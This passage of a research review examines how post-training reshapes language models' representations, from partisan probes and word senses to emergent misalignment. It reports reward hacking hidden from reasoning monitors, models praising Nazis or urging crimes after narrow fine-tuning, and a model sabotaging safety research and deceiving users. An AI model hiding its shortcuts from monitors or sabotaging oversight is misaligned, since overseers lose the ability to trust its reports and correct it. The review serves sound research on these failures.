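| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

All the changes are in the same direction, but the labels are unreliable. The people Liang and colleagues asked to apply them barely agreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The AI judge matched the majority's answer 70% to 90% of the time. The fall from 0.575 to 0.269 is therefore best read as an example of what RLHF can do when raters can't check the answer and are pleased by good news. A reward based on customers' satisfaction after the product arrived would do much less to encourage invented features.

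### Partisan text and neutral answers

Developers sometimes want a model to leave information unused. Given the words "Abortion access in America should be", the base version of Llama 3.1 8B continues with "a right, not a privilege" and argues for that position. The instruct version calls the topic complex and sets out arguments on each side. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined whether the training behind this change had removed the model's representation of party politics. Meta trained the instruct version with several rounds of SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning, so the comparison reflects the combined effect of training on example answers and on preferences.

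Tam used a direction from a probe trained on the instruct model's activations for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one 93.5% of the time, so the instruct model encodes differences between the parties. Tam then gave the base and instruct models 84 unfinished sentences, some political and some about subjects such as cooking steak, and scored their activations along the same direction. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), and the instruct model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07).

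According to Tam, training left the partisan structure in place and compressed the variation along it. The experiment provides evidence of that structure only in the instruct model. The probe was not trained on the base model's activations, so Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan. Finding out whether the base model had the same direction would take a second probe. The compression may also not be specifically political. Over the 84 sentences, the instruct model activated 244 different sparse-autoencoder features and the base model 706, which suggests that the instruct model's activations had become more uniform in general. Measuring the spread along unrelated directions would show how much of the compression concerns politics.

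A score on this direction can also reflect style. The instruct model's average was 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. About two-thirds of that figure is a constant that comes from the average congressional tweet. One feature, which responds to numbered lists, cited statistics and formal phrasing, accounts for most of what the individual features added. The tweets that activated it most were nearly all Republican, but the similarity among them was in their format.

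Tam also identified five features that track recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. In the instruct model, all five were zero for every sentence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the autoencoder keeps only the 64 strongest features, so a small drop in rank can take a feature to zero, as in the *Feature Drift* experiments. The features were also rarely active in the base model, and one labelled as social justice advocacy also responded to sentences about breakfast and buying a car.

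The steering experiment is stronger evidence because it tests what the features do. Tam added two of the political features to each model's activations while it completed 12 sentences. With the anti-Biden feature turned up, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruct model described what they were designed to do. Tam concludes that training severed the causal path from partisan features to text, but "weakened" would fit the evidence better. At the strongest setting, each political feature moved the partisan score by less than 1.5 points, compared with 12 for the full direction. In Tam's earlier work, steering the instruct model along the full direction changed its text and sometimes reversed its stance. Tam also points out that steering shifts the partisan score equally in both models, but that follows from the arithmetic of adding a vector and isn't a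 finding about either model.

The base model's text doesn't show a partisan position behind the instruct model's neutrality, which Tam calls a mask. The base model wrote about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the foundation's own voice, and about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". It called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right. These passages continue different kinds of document, and the same model can write all of them, so they don't reflect a single hidden view. The instruct model also needs some representation of partisanship to recognise slanted text or describe both sides fairly, as a civil servant must know the parties' positions to write a neutral briefing.

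If values are whatever guides a model's choices, reducing the influence of partisan features on its answers is a real change of values, even if the features remain intact. A stricter definition would require the change to last across different situations, and there is less evidence for that. Tam suggests that a long conversation in which a user reveals their politics could bring partisan text back, but the test sentences contained no information about the user, so they didn't test this. Better evidence that training only hid a political lean comes from other research Tam cites, in which models lean left on questionnaires that force them to agree or disagree. Tam attributes this to the format, since a model that can't hedge has to pick an answer, but a hidden lean would produce the same result. Researchers could check by reversing the wording of the statements and seeing whether the models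 still lean left.

### Shortcuts missing from the written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to see how a model reached its answer. Training can change this text without changing the behaviour it describes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", earns the reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model told to fix a program might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

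The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that the penalty was working.

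These figures measure different things, but they can be combined by assuming that a 26% rise in the signs means 26% more hacks. If there were 100 hacks at the start, silent hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, and acknowledged ones would fall from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the telltale words, so a monitor that searched for those words would have missed more than just the silent hacks.

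We would expect this shift from the reward formula. A grader that can read the reasoning will presumably catch a hack more often when the reasoning mentions it, so the penalty falls mostly on acknowledged hacks. Training can then reduce the penalty by making the model either solve the task honestly or hack without mentioning it. In this run, the odds of a hack being silent rose about 4.5-fold. In a comparable Google run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at roughly the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, although a comparison between two small runs can't rule out other causes. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

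This experiment used reinforcement learning with an automatic penalty rather than human preferences, but a human rater who marks down answers for admitting a fault could create the same incentive. The experiment measured only what the model wrote and did, so it remains unclear whether the model still represented a silent hack as a shortcut or had come to produce such solutions without activating that concept. A probe trained on activations from acknowledged hacks and then applied to silent ones could help distinguish these possibilities. If the probe still detected the shortcut, developers could use it to notice hacks that the model omits from its written reasoning.

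## Does post-training change how a model relates concepts?

A model can keep all its concepts through post-training and still relate them differently. Training could move "cat" closer to "meow" than to "rat" in the activations. It could make the colour sense of "black" more active than the racial one, or mix moral judgements into judgements about grammar. Researchers have looked for all of these changes, mostly by comparing instruct models with their base models, so most of the results describe post-training as a whole rather than RLHF alone.

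### Similar words and similar emotions

The most direct approach is to compare which words a model represents as similar before and after post-training. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) used 2,539 sets of three words that people had already judged, deciding for example whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat". For each model, it measured how often the word whose activations had the higher cosine similarity to those for "cat" was also the word most people chose. The table shows the results at each model's best layer. Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time on average.

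| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 82% |
| OpenELM 1.1B | 81% | 80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 79% |
| Minitron 4B | 59% | 78% |

The effect depends heavily on the model family. Llama and OpenELM hardly changed, while Qwen2.5 and Minitron moved much closer to human judgements. But a model's score can stay about the same even if the way it relates concepts changes. If a base model is right on 81% of the sets and its instruct version on 82%, the two could still disagree on as many as 37%, because they might make their mistakes on different sets.

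Post-training may also have produced the rise in Qwen2.5 by exposing relations between words that the base model already encoded, without teaching it much that was new. The rise is almost the same at all four sizes tested, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, which suggests that it comes from some general property of how these base models arrange their activations. Cosine similarity is sensitive to a few very large activations. For example, two words with activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. If training shrinks the shared 10 to 1, the similarity falls to 0, although the second activation, which distinguishes the words, hasn't changed.

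A model may also fail to use the similarities in its activations. When Linhardt and colleagues asked the smallest Qwen2.5 instruct model which word was closer, its answers matched the majority 44% of the time, while its activations matched 80% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version's answers matched 79% of the time, as often as its activations did.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) made a similar comparison for eight emotions. One set of texts contained emotion words such as "devastated". The other described situations, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched, without naming a feeling. In Llama 3 8B, probes could tell the emotions apart in the second set about equally well before and after post-training. They scored 0.988 for the base model and 0.981 for the instruct model, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

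The grouping of the texts changed. Keeman measured this with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when texts lie close to others in their own group and far from the nearest other group.

| Model | By emotion: base | By emotion: instruct | By type of text: base | By type of text: instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.108 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.117 | 0.066 |
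| Gemma 2 9B | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.133 |

Before post-training, Llama 3 8B mainly grouped texts by whether they contained emotion words. Afterwards it grouped them mainly by emotion, so a scene that conveyed grief without naming it lay closer to a text that named it. Gemma changed in the opposite direction. Keeman presents these results as exploratory and suggests that the effect may depend on the model family. The scores for these groupings are all close to zero, so the groups overlap heavily.

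The choice of layer may explain the reversal better than the training does. Keeman measured grouping at the layer where each model's probe worked best. On the texts with emotion words, that was layer 18 of 32 in the base version of Llama 3 8B and layer 32 in the instruct version. In Gemma, it was layer 33 of 42 in the base version and layer 22 in the instruct version. If the grouping scores come from these same layers, the version that grouped texts by emotion was the one measured at the later layer in both families. The probes were almost perfect at many layers, so the choice among them was nearly arbitrary.

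*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) proposes running the same analysis on the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B, which would be a cleaner test. It also describes an earlier comparison that used the same probes on a model before and after post-training. The activation patterns stayed largely the same, with some consistent shifts.

Other comparisons found little or no change. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) measured how similarly models handle subject–verb agreement in different languages. In five pairs of base and instruct models, including versions of Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral, the changes were modest and had no consistent direction. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examined the matrix that converts a model's final activations into token scores and, for each of the matrix's main directions, listed the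 tokens it promotes. These lists were virtually identical in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B.

In Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, several directions that favoured brackets and punctuation before post-training favoured Turkish, Korean and English words afterwards. Together with the word-similarity results, this suggests that post-training rearranges Qwen2.5 more than some other model families. The size of the change is uncertain, because a small adjustment to a matrix can mix two directions that are about equally important.

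Wang and colleagues matched the directions linked to sycophancy across 23 models and measured how well the positions of the same texts along them correlated between models. The average correlation was 0.75 between a base model and its own instruct version, 0.63 between models in the same family and 0.48 between models from different families, compared with 0.22 for randomly chosen neurons. At least for this behaviour, an instruct model is therefore closer on average to its base model than to other models in its family. Some of the gap between the two is probably measurement error.

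Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. *Capsule Lens* (2026) does so for Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text. It trained the model with PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, on a dataset of questions about pictures. The directions for visual concepts barely changed, except in the last layer. The training adjusted only a small set of added parameters and used no human preferences, so RLHF on a full model might change them more.

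### Which sense of a word becomes active

Training can change which concept a word activates without changing the distances between concepts. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied this with "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or races. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs and gave them to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 70B.

An implicit prompt lists two words, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and tells the model to write "black" after one and "white" after the other. The matching explicit prompt asks how strongly the model agrees that one colour word is more closely related to "grenade" and the other to "walkman". Other pairs contrast pleasant words with unpleasant ones, or innocence with guilt. A model that paired the words at random on implicit prompts would link "black" with the negative word half the time.

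Biased answers to the explicit prompts fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the instruct model, but on the implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with the negative word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues propose that post-training made the colour sense of "black" dominate when the context is ambiguous. They suggest that the model's safeguards against racial bias respond only when it represents race, so an ambiguous prompt doesn't trigger them.

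Two variations on the implicit prompts support the claim about colour. When the prompt told the instruct model to consider the words "purely as colors", the model linked "black" with the negative word 93.6% of the time, almost the same as without that instruction. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the model linked the negative word with the Black person's name only 38.5% of the time, and more often with the white person's name.

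These results also make it debatable whether the 91.4% reflects racial bias. English has many negative associations with black as a colour, as in "black magic" and "a black mark", and the model may have relied on those. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging how an answer might affect a reader, but it doesn't establish that the model became more prejudiced about people. The base model's 49.6% on explicit prompts is also hard to interpret. It is close to what random answers might produce, so some of the fall may have come from the model learning to answer such questions at all.

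The researchers used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B to see which sense was active. They gave it a prompt asking whether "something" refers to race or color, then replaced the activations for "something" with those for "black" or "white" from one of the bias prompts. They recorded how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The race-blind score is the change for "color" minus the change for "race", averaged over the layers that supplied the activations. For example, if the probability of "color" rises by 0.15 and that of "race" falls by 0.04, the score is 0.19.

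| Words in the bias prompt | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white", implicit | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", explicit | −0.051 | 0.005 |
| "Black" and "white" purely as colours, implicit | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names, implicit | −0.038 | −0.345 |

In the instruct model, the ordinary implicit prompts scored almost exactly the same as prompts that specified colours, and very differently from prompts with names. This is good evidence that the colour sense was the active one.

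The base model's scores are less informative, because the model may simply be bad at answering a multiple-choice question about inserted activations. Sun and colleagues interpret a score near zero as a sign that the model represents both senses about equally, but the base model also scored near zero for names such as DeShawn and for words that the prompt defined as colours. Those two groups should have scored differently if the test worked in this model. The test therefore shows which sense dominates after post-training, but not whether post-training made it dominant.

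The researchers also had the 70-billion-parameter models describe their own activations in words. Descriptions related to race fell from an average of 96 in the base model to 25 in the instruct model on implicit prompts, which fits the proposed explanation. But they also fell from 130 to 52 on explicit prompts, where the instruct model was much less biased. Post-training may have made the model less likely to write about race in general, whatever its activations contained.

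To test the explanation more directly, Sun and colleagues saved the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white." and inserted them into implicit prompts in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The share of answers linking "black" with the negative word fell from 97.3% to 71.2% on average, and from 90% to 57.5% for weapons. Inserting the activations worked best in early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

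This is causal evidence that the early representation of these words affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the racial sense triggered a safeguard. Damaging the activations in any way might push the answers towards 50%, so a useful control would insert activations from the phrase "Color: black and white." instead. The 8B model also gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. If the smaller model has a safeguard against racial bias, that safeguard often fails even on explicit prompts, so it is unlikely to explain the fall.

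Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the 8B model on 431 examples that treated ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" as references to race. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 42.4% on implicit prompts, and from 61.1% to as little as 0.5% on explicit ones. The example answers were statements about racial disparities, so they may have taught the model to be careful about race as well as to recognise it. Some of the fine-tuned models also gave unclear answers about 17% of the time, up from 0.7%, and unclear answers are less likely to count as biased.

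The strongest result is about behaviour. Llama 3's post-training reduced one kind of association while increasing another that looks similar. That post-training included training on example answers as well as preference training, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Morality, grammar and price

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from grammatical quality, as people easily do. They started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medication. They wrote four versions of each, from one with no grammatical errors to one with several, so that morality and grammar varied independently across the 68 sentences. People rated the sentences from −10 to 10 for either morality or grammar, and the two sets of average ratings were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05).

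Ratings from the instruct version of Qwen2.5 7B had a correlation of 0.46. The model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence contains no errors. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", which contains an error.

Morality influenced the model's grammar ratings, but its moral ratings closely matched people's (r = 0.97) and had almost no relation to grammar. The model's grammar ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with people's grammar ratings and 0.43 with people's moral ratings. Because people's grammar and moral ratings are nearly independent of each other, squaring these correlations shows that grammar explains about 55% of the variation in the model's grammar ratings and morality about 18%.

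Cho and colleagues found the same tendency in many open models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, but not in the closed models they tested. They also checked two other explanations. One was that sentences about wrongdoing might be rarer in text, as ungrammatical sentences are, but the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B remained after they adjusted for how predictable each sentence was. The other was that the model might respond to unpleasantness rather than immorality. Across 11 models, the average correlation with grammar ratings was 0.18 for pleasant or unpleasant sentences that were morally neutral, about half the 0.37 for moral content.

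A second set of 68 sentences replaced the grammatical errors with objects at four price levels. In one, a nurse wears a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega while the narrator donates a kidney. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the objects' prices. For GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.60.

This part of the study is less convincing because the instructions were ambiguous. The prompt asked for the economic value of the sentence, and a model could reasonably rate a donated kidney above any watch. The researchers compared the answers with retail prices rather than with answers from people given the same instructions. When they told the models to rate the market price of the item mentioned, only 5 of the 19 models that had shown the effect still showed a significant one. Defining grammaticality removed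 the equivalent effect in 5 of 11 models.

Asking a model to reason step by step before rating helped more, removing the significant correlations between morality and grammar in all 11 models and those between morality and price in 15 of 19. These models can evidently distinguish the different kinds of value, but they don't always do so when they answer immediately.

Cho and colleagues also looked for the overlap in the activations. They found a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 sentences about bad actions from the average for 48 about good ones, and did the same for grammar and price. In Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' scores along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of up to 0.75. For morality and price, the correlation was 0.37 in layer 9 but −0.80 in layer 17. The model's ratings of morality and price were positively correlated, so the directions in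 a single layer are a poor guide to the model's ratings.

To test whether the moral direction affects other judgements, Cho and colleagues reversed each activation's component along it. They did this by subtracting the component twice, because subtracting it once didn't reliably affect moral ratings. In the toy network from earlier, subtracting the truth component once from the statement at (3, −1) lowered its score from 4 to 0. Subtracting it again gives (1, −3), which scores −4.

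Reversing the moral component in Qwen2.5 7B made its moral ratings less accurate, as expected, and left its ratings of unrelated qualities such as animal size unchanged. It also made the model's other value ratings more accurate. The correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and its grammar ratings moved closer to people's. These results are better evidence than correlations alone that moral information interferes with the model's other value judgements.

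It is less clear how the reversal helps. If a grammar rating is the true grammar score plus a fraction of the moral score, reversing the moral score would turn a bias in favour of good deeds into an equal bias against them, with no gain in accuracy. But the researchers intervened at one layer at a time, so other layers may have restored part of the moral information, leaving its total effect on the grammar rating close to zero. This restoration would also explain why the model's moral ratings stayed fairly accurate.

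Morality's overlap with grammar and price can arise from pretraining alone, so these results don't show that preference training caused it. Cho and colleagues compared base and instruct versions of three models, using only activations because base models are poor at giving ratings. Morality was significantly correlated with both grammar and price in all three base models. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the base and instruct versions didn't differ significantly.

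The correlations did differ between the versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B before and after post-training. In one layer of Mistral, the correlation between morality and price differed by 1.31. Correlations range from −1 to 1, so it must have been positive in one version and negative in the other. Post-training seems to have changed the relationship substantially in that layer.

Cho and colleagues suspect that both pretraining and post-training contribute. Ordinary text uses "good" for deeds, sentences and objects alike, which could give them similar representations. Post-training might then make the representations of things that earn similar rewards more alike. Their experiments don't test the second idea. Researchers could test it by measuring the overlap in versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, one of the affected models, saved after each training stage.

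### Differences between simulated people

Social scientists sometimes use language models in place of human participants. This works only if the simulated people differ as real people do, including in how they relate concepts. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) is an early study of this problem. The 7-billion-parameter models it tested are now well out of date, but its way of measuring diversity is still useful.

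In one test, each simulated person twice chose the colour they most associated with a word such as "fame". For each word, Murthy and colleagues compared how much one person's two choices differed with how much different people's choices differed:

diversity = |difference within a person − difference between people| / √2

The score measures how much more colour choices differ between people than within one person, averaged over the simulated people. If one person's choices differ by 10 units on a scale of perceived colour and different people's choices differ by 40, the score is 30/√2, or about 21. If everyone chose at random from the same range of colours, the two differences would be about equal and the score would be close to zero, however varied the colours were. The score therefore distinguishes people who have different associations from people who are all equally unsure. Real people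 scored 15.82.

In another test, the simulated people answered questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" A statistical model then grouped people with similar answers and estimated the probability that the population held more than one version of a concept. In earlier research with human participants, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians.

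Murthy and colleagues created the simulated people by either making the models' choice of tokens more random or putting text before each question, such as a description of a person's age, job and home town. None of the models matched human diversity in the colour test, and only a few did in the similarity test. Models with preference training were usually no more diverse than their counterparts, although the Gemma pair was an exception in some conditions. On average, preference training was associated with a fall of 0.495 in the colour measure and of 0.079 in the probability of multiple concepts. The first figure is small if it is in the same units as the human score.

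This comparison comes closer than most to isolating preference training, partly because the researchers excluded the only base model they tested, which gave too many invalid answers. That left four pairs comparing models trained on instructions with models that had also had preference training, usually with preferences from an AI. But in two of the pairs, the models weren't successive stages of the same model. One version of Zephyr, for instance, was compared with Mistral-Instruct but came from the base version of Mistral, so the two were also trained on different example answers. In the other two pairs, one model was trained directly from the other, but Openchat, the starting point for Starling, had already been through reinforcement learning, and Tülu 2, the starting point for its DPO version, gave too many invalid answers in the colour test.

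The simulated people gave varied answers despite their low diversity on these measures. On the similarity questions, two real people agreed about 50% of the time, and two simulated people agreed about as often or less. But the simulated people's answers didn't vary in the consistent patterns that would suggest different concepts.

*SimBench* (2025) later compared how well 13 base models and their instruct versions predicted the distribution of human answers to survey and experimental questions. Post-training improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer, but made predictions worse on questions where opinion was most divided.

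Post-training narrows a model's outputs, which could produce this pattern without changing how the model relates concepts. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and post-training sharpens these to 98% and 2%. The model's error falls from 20 percentage points to 8 if people split 90 to 10 on the same answers, but rises from 20 points to 48 if they split 50 to 50.

The similarity between words in a model's activations doesn't capture human disagreement well either. Linhardt and colleagues checked whether the activations favoured one word more clearly when people agreed more strongly about it. The correlation was below 0.4 in both base and instruct models. At least for these single words, the similarities in the base models held little information about human disagreement, so post-training had little to remove.

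## Why does rewarding one behaviour change others?

Training a model on one behaviour often changes other behaviours that the training didn't target. In the goblin case, a reward that applied to a single ChatGPT personality seems to have changed the model's vocabulary in other conversations too. Experiments have produced much larger changes. In one, a model trained to write insecure code began recommending crimes.

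One explanation is that the model has already learned to associate such behaviours during pretraining. In pretraining text, someone who gives reckless advice on one subject is more likely than most people to be reckless or dishonest about others. Training that makes one of these behaviours more likely may therefore make the others more likely too.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the best-known example in 2025, when they used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

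How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports original rates of 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One contained secure code. The other contained the same insecure code, but the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a class on computer security. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the spread must have depended on the request as well as the code. However, a legitimate reason doesn't always prevent broad misalignment. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on both kinds of insecure code, training on the requests with a legitimate reason produced slightly more misaligned answers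 (4.5–8.0%) than training on those without one (1.8–5.2%).

The effect doesn't require a large model or harmful data. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with only 0.5 billion parameters. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced it by training on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Features for characters

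Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training to find what connects the training task to the other behaviours. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code by using supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on answers in one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers, but not correct ones, made the model broadly misaligned in every subject they tested. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

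The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity on a set of test questions had risen most after fine-tuning, and turned each one up in the original GPT-4o to see which caused misalignment. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Several of the other strong features respond to sarcasm.

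Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning amplifies these features because they make the wrong answers in the training data more probable. The same features also promote many other kinds of bad behaviour, so those increase too. The toxic persona feature became more active even when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Turning up a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. As a control, they turned up random features from among those whose activity had shifted most in three of the models. These made 0.06% to 0.20% of answers misaligned on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen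 by their descriptions. But the features that fine-tuning had amplified most did not have the strongest effects when turned up, so the experiments show that character features can cause misalignment, but not how much each one contributes to a fine-tuned model's misalignment.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic apply this idea to post-training in general. During pretraining, a network learns to predict text written by or about many kinds of characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose side of the conversation the model writes. To predict how a training example will change the model, we should ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

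A toy calculation shows the reasoning. Suppose the model starts with a 98% probability that the Assistant is honest and competent and a 2% probability that it is malicious. An honest assistant adds an unrequested security flaw 1% of the time, and a malicious one does so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed answer raises the probability of the malicious character from 2% to

0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 51%

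If the user wanted flawed code for a class, both characters might provide it 90% of the time, so the probability would stay at 2%. Training adjusts parameters in small steps and doesn't carry out this calculation, but the persona selection model predicts changes in the same direction.

The account also covers changes unrelated to harm. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct for part of the 19th century. The two behaviours are otherwise very different, but the same kind of writer would show both.

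Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They also note that the evidence from inside networks may be biased. If features left over from pretraining are easier to interpret than new ones, researchers will mostly find old features, however many new ones post-training has added.

Evidence about where the characters come from is mixed. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the text that most activated the features behind misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on the same content did. These results are compatible with the persona selection model, since a story about a villain is little evidence about how the Assistant behaves.

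Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the question-and-answer form or AI-generated phrasing may matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that AI-generated phrasing isn't essential. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from StackOverflow data, and the lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment. The highest-voted answers also caused some, which is hard to explain by saying that the model took on the character of someone who gives good answers.

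### Rewarding bad behaviour

These results all come from SFT, which supplies full answers, whereas reinforcement learning supplies only a score. Wang and colleagues tested whether a score is enough to cause broad misalignment by training o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Another model graded its answers and gave high scores to inaccurate health, legal or car advice, or to insecure code. Broad misalignment increased during training, and in its reasoning o3-mini sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy". A score contains very little information, so this result suggests that the broad change was easy to reach from the existing model.

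After reinforcement learning, versions of o3-mini that had not been through safety training became more misaligned than the standard version. Supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o produced no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's initial habits matter more in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally.

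Developers don't normally reward bad advice on purpose, but they may accidentally reward a model for cheating. Wang and colleagues also studied a model trained to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but it was more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight. The toxic persona feature was also more active.

Anthropic found a wider spread of behaviour changes in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). As *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, the model first learned about reward hacks from text, then was trained with reinforcement learning on tasks where such hacks worked. It learned to exploit the reward, and at about the same point in training it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying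 to sabotage safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic also found that the model remained misaligned in some contexts after RLHF.

The timing suggests that cheating and sabotage are connected, but it doesn't suggest that the model had adopted a malicious character. The model might instead have learned to seek reward for its own sake, which would also lead it to interfere with anything that limited its reward.

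None of these experiments rewarded the bad behaviour through human preferences. The closest case is a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI trained for internal tests, using a reward model that favoured answering every request. Wang and colleagues found that it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users who hadn't raised the subject. They think rewarding compliance probably caused this, but they didn't test that by training the model with a different reward.

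### Rewarding good behaviour

In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI published the opposite experiment. They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate difficult conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and education. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two models with the same amount of computing. One was trained on OpenAI's standard data, and the other on the same data with 5% replaced by the new conversations.

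The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that others had built independently. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

Another experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. For example, its score for avoiding reward hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score on a general misalignment test rose from 84.0% to 87.7%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

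The reward mattered more than the conversations. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, results didn't improve significantly on any of the ten.

Some of the gain might have come from more frequent refusals. The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

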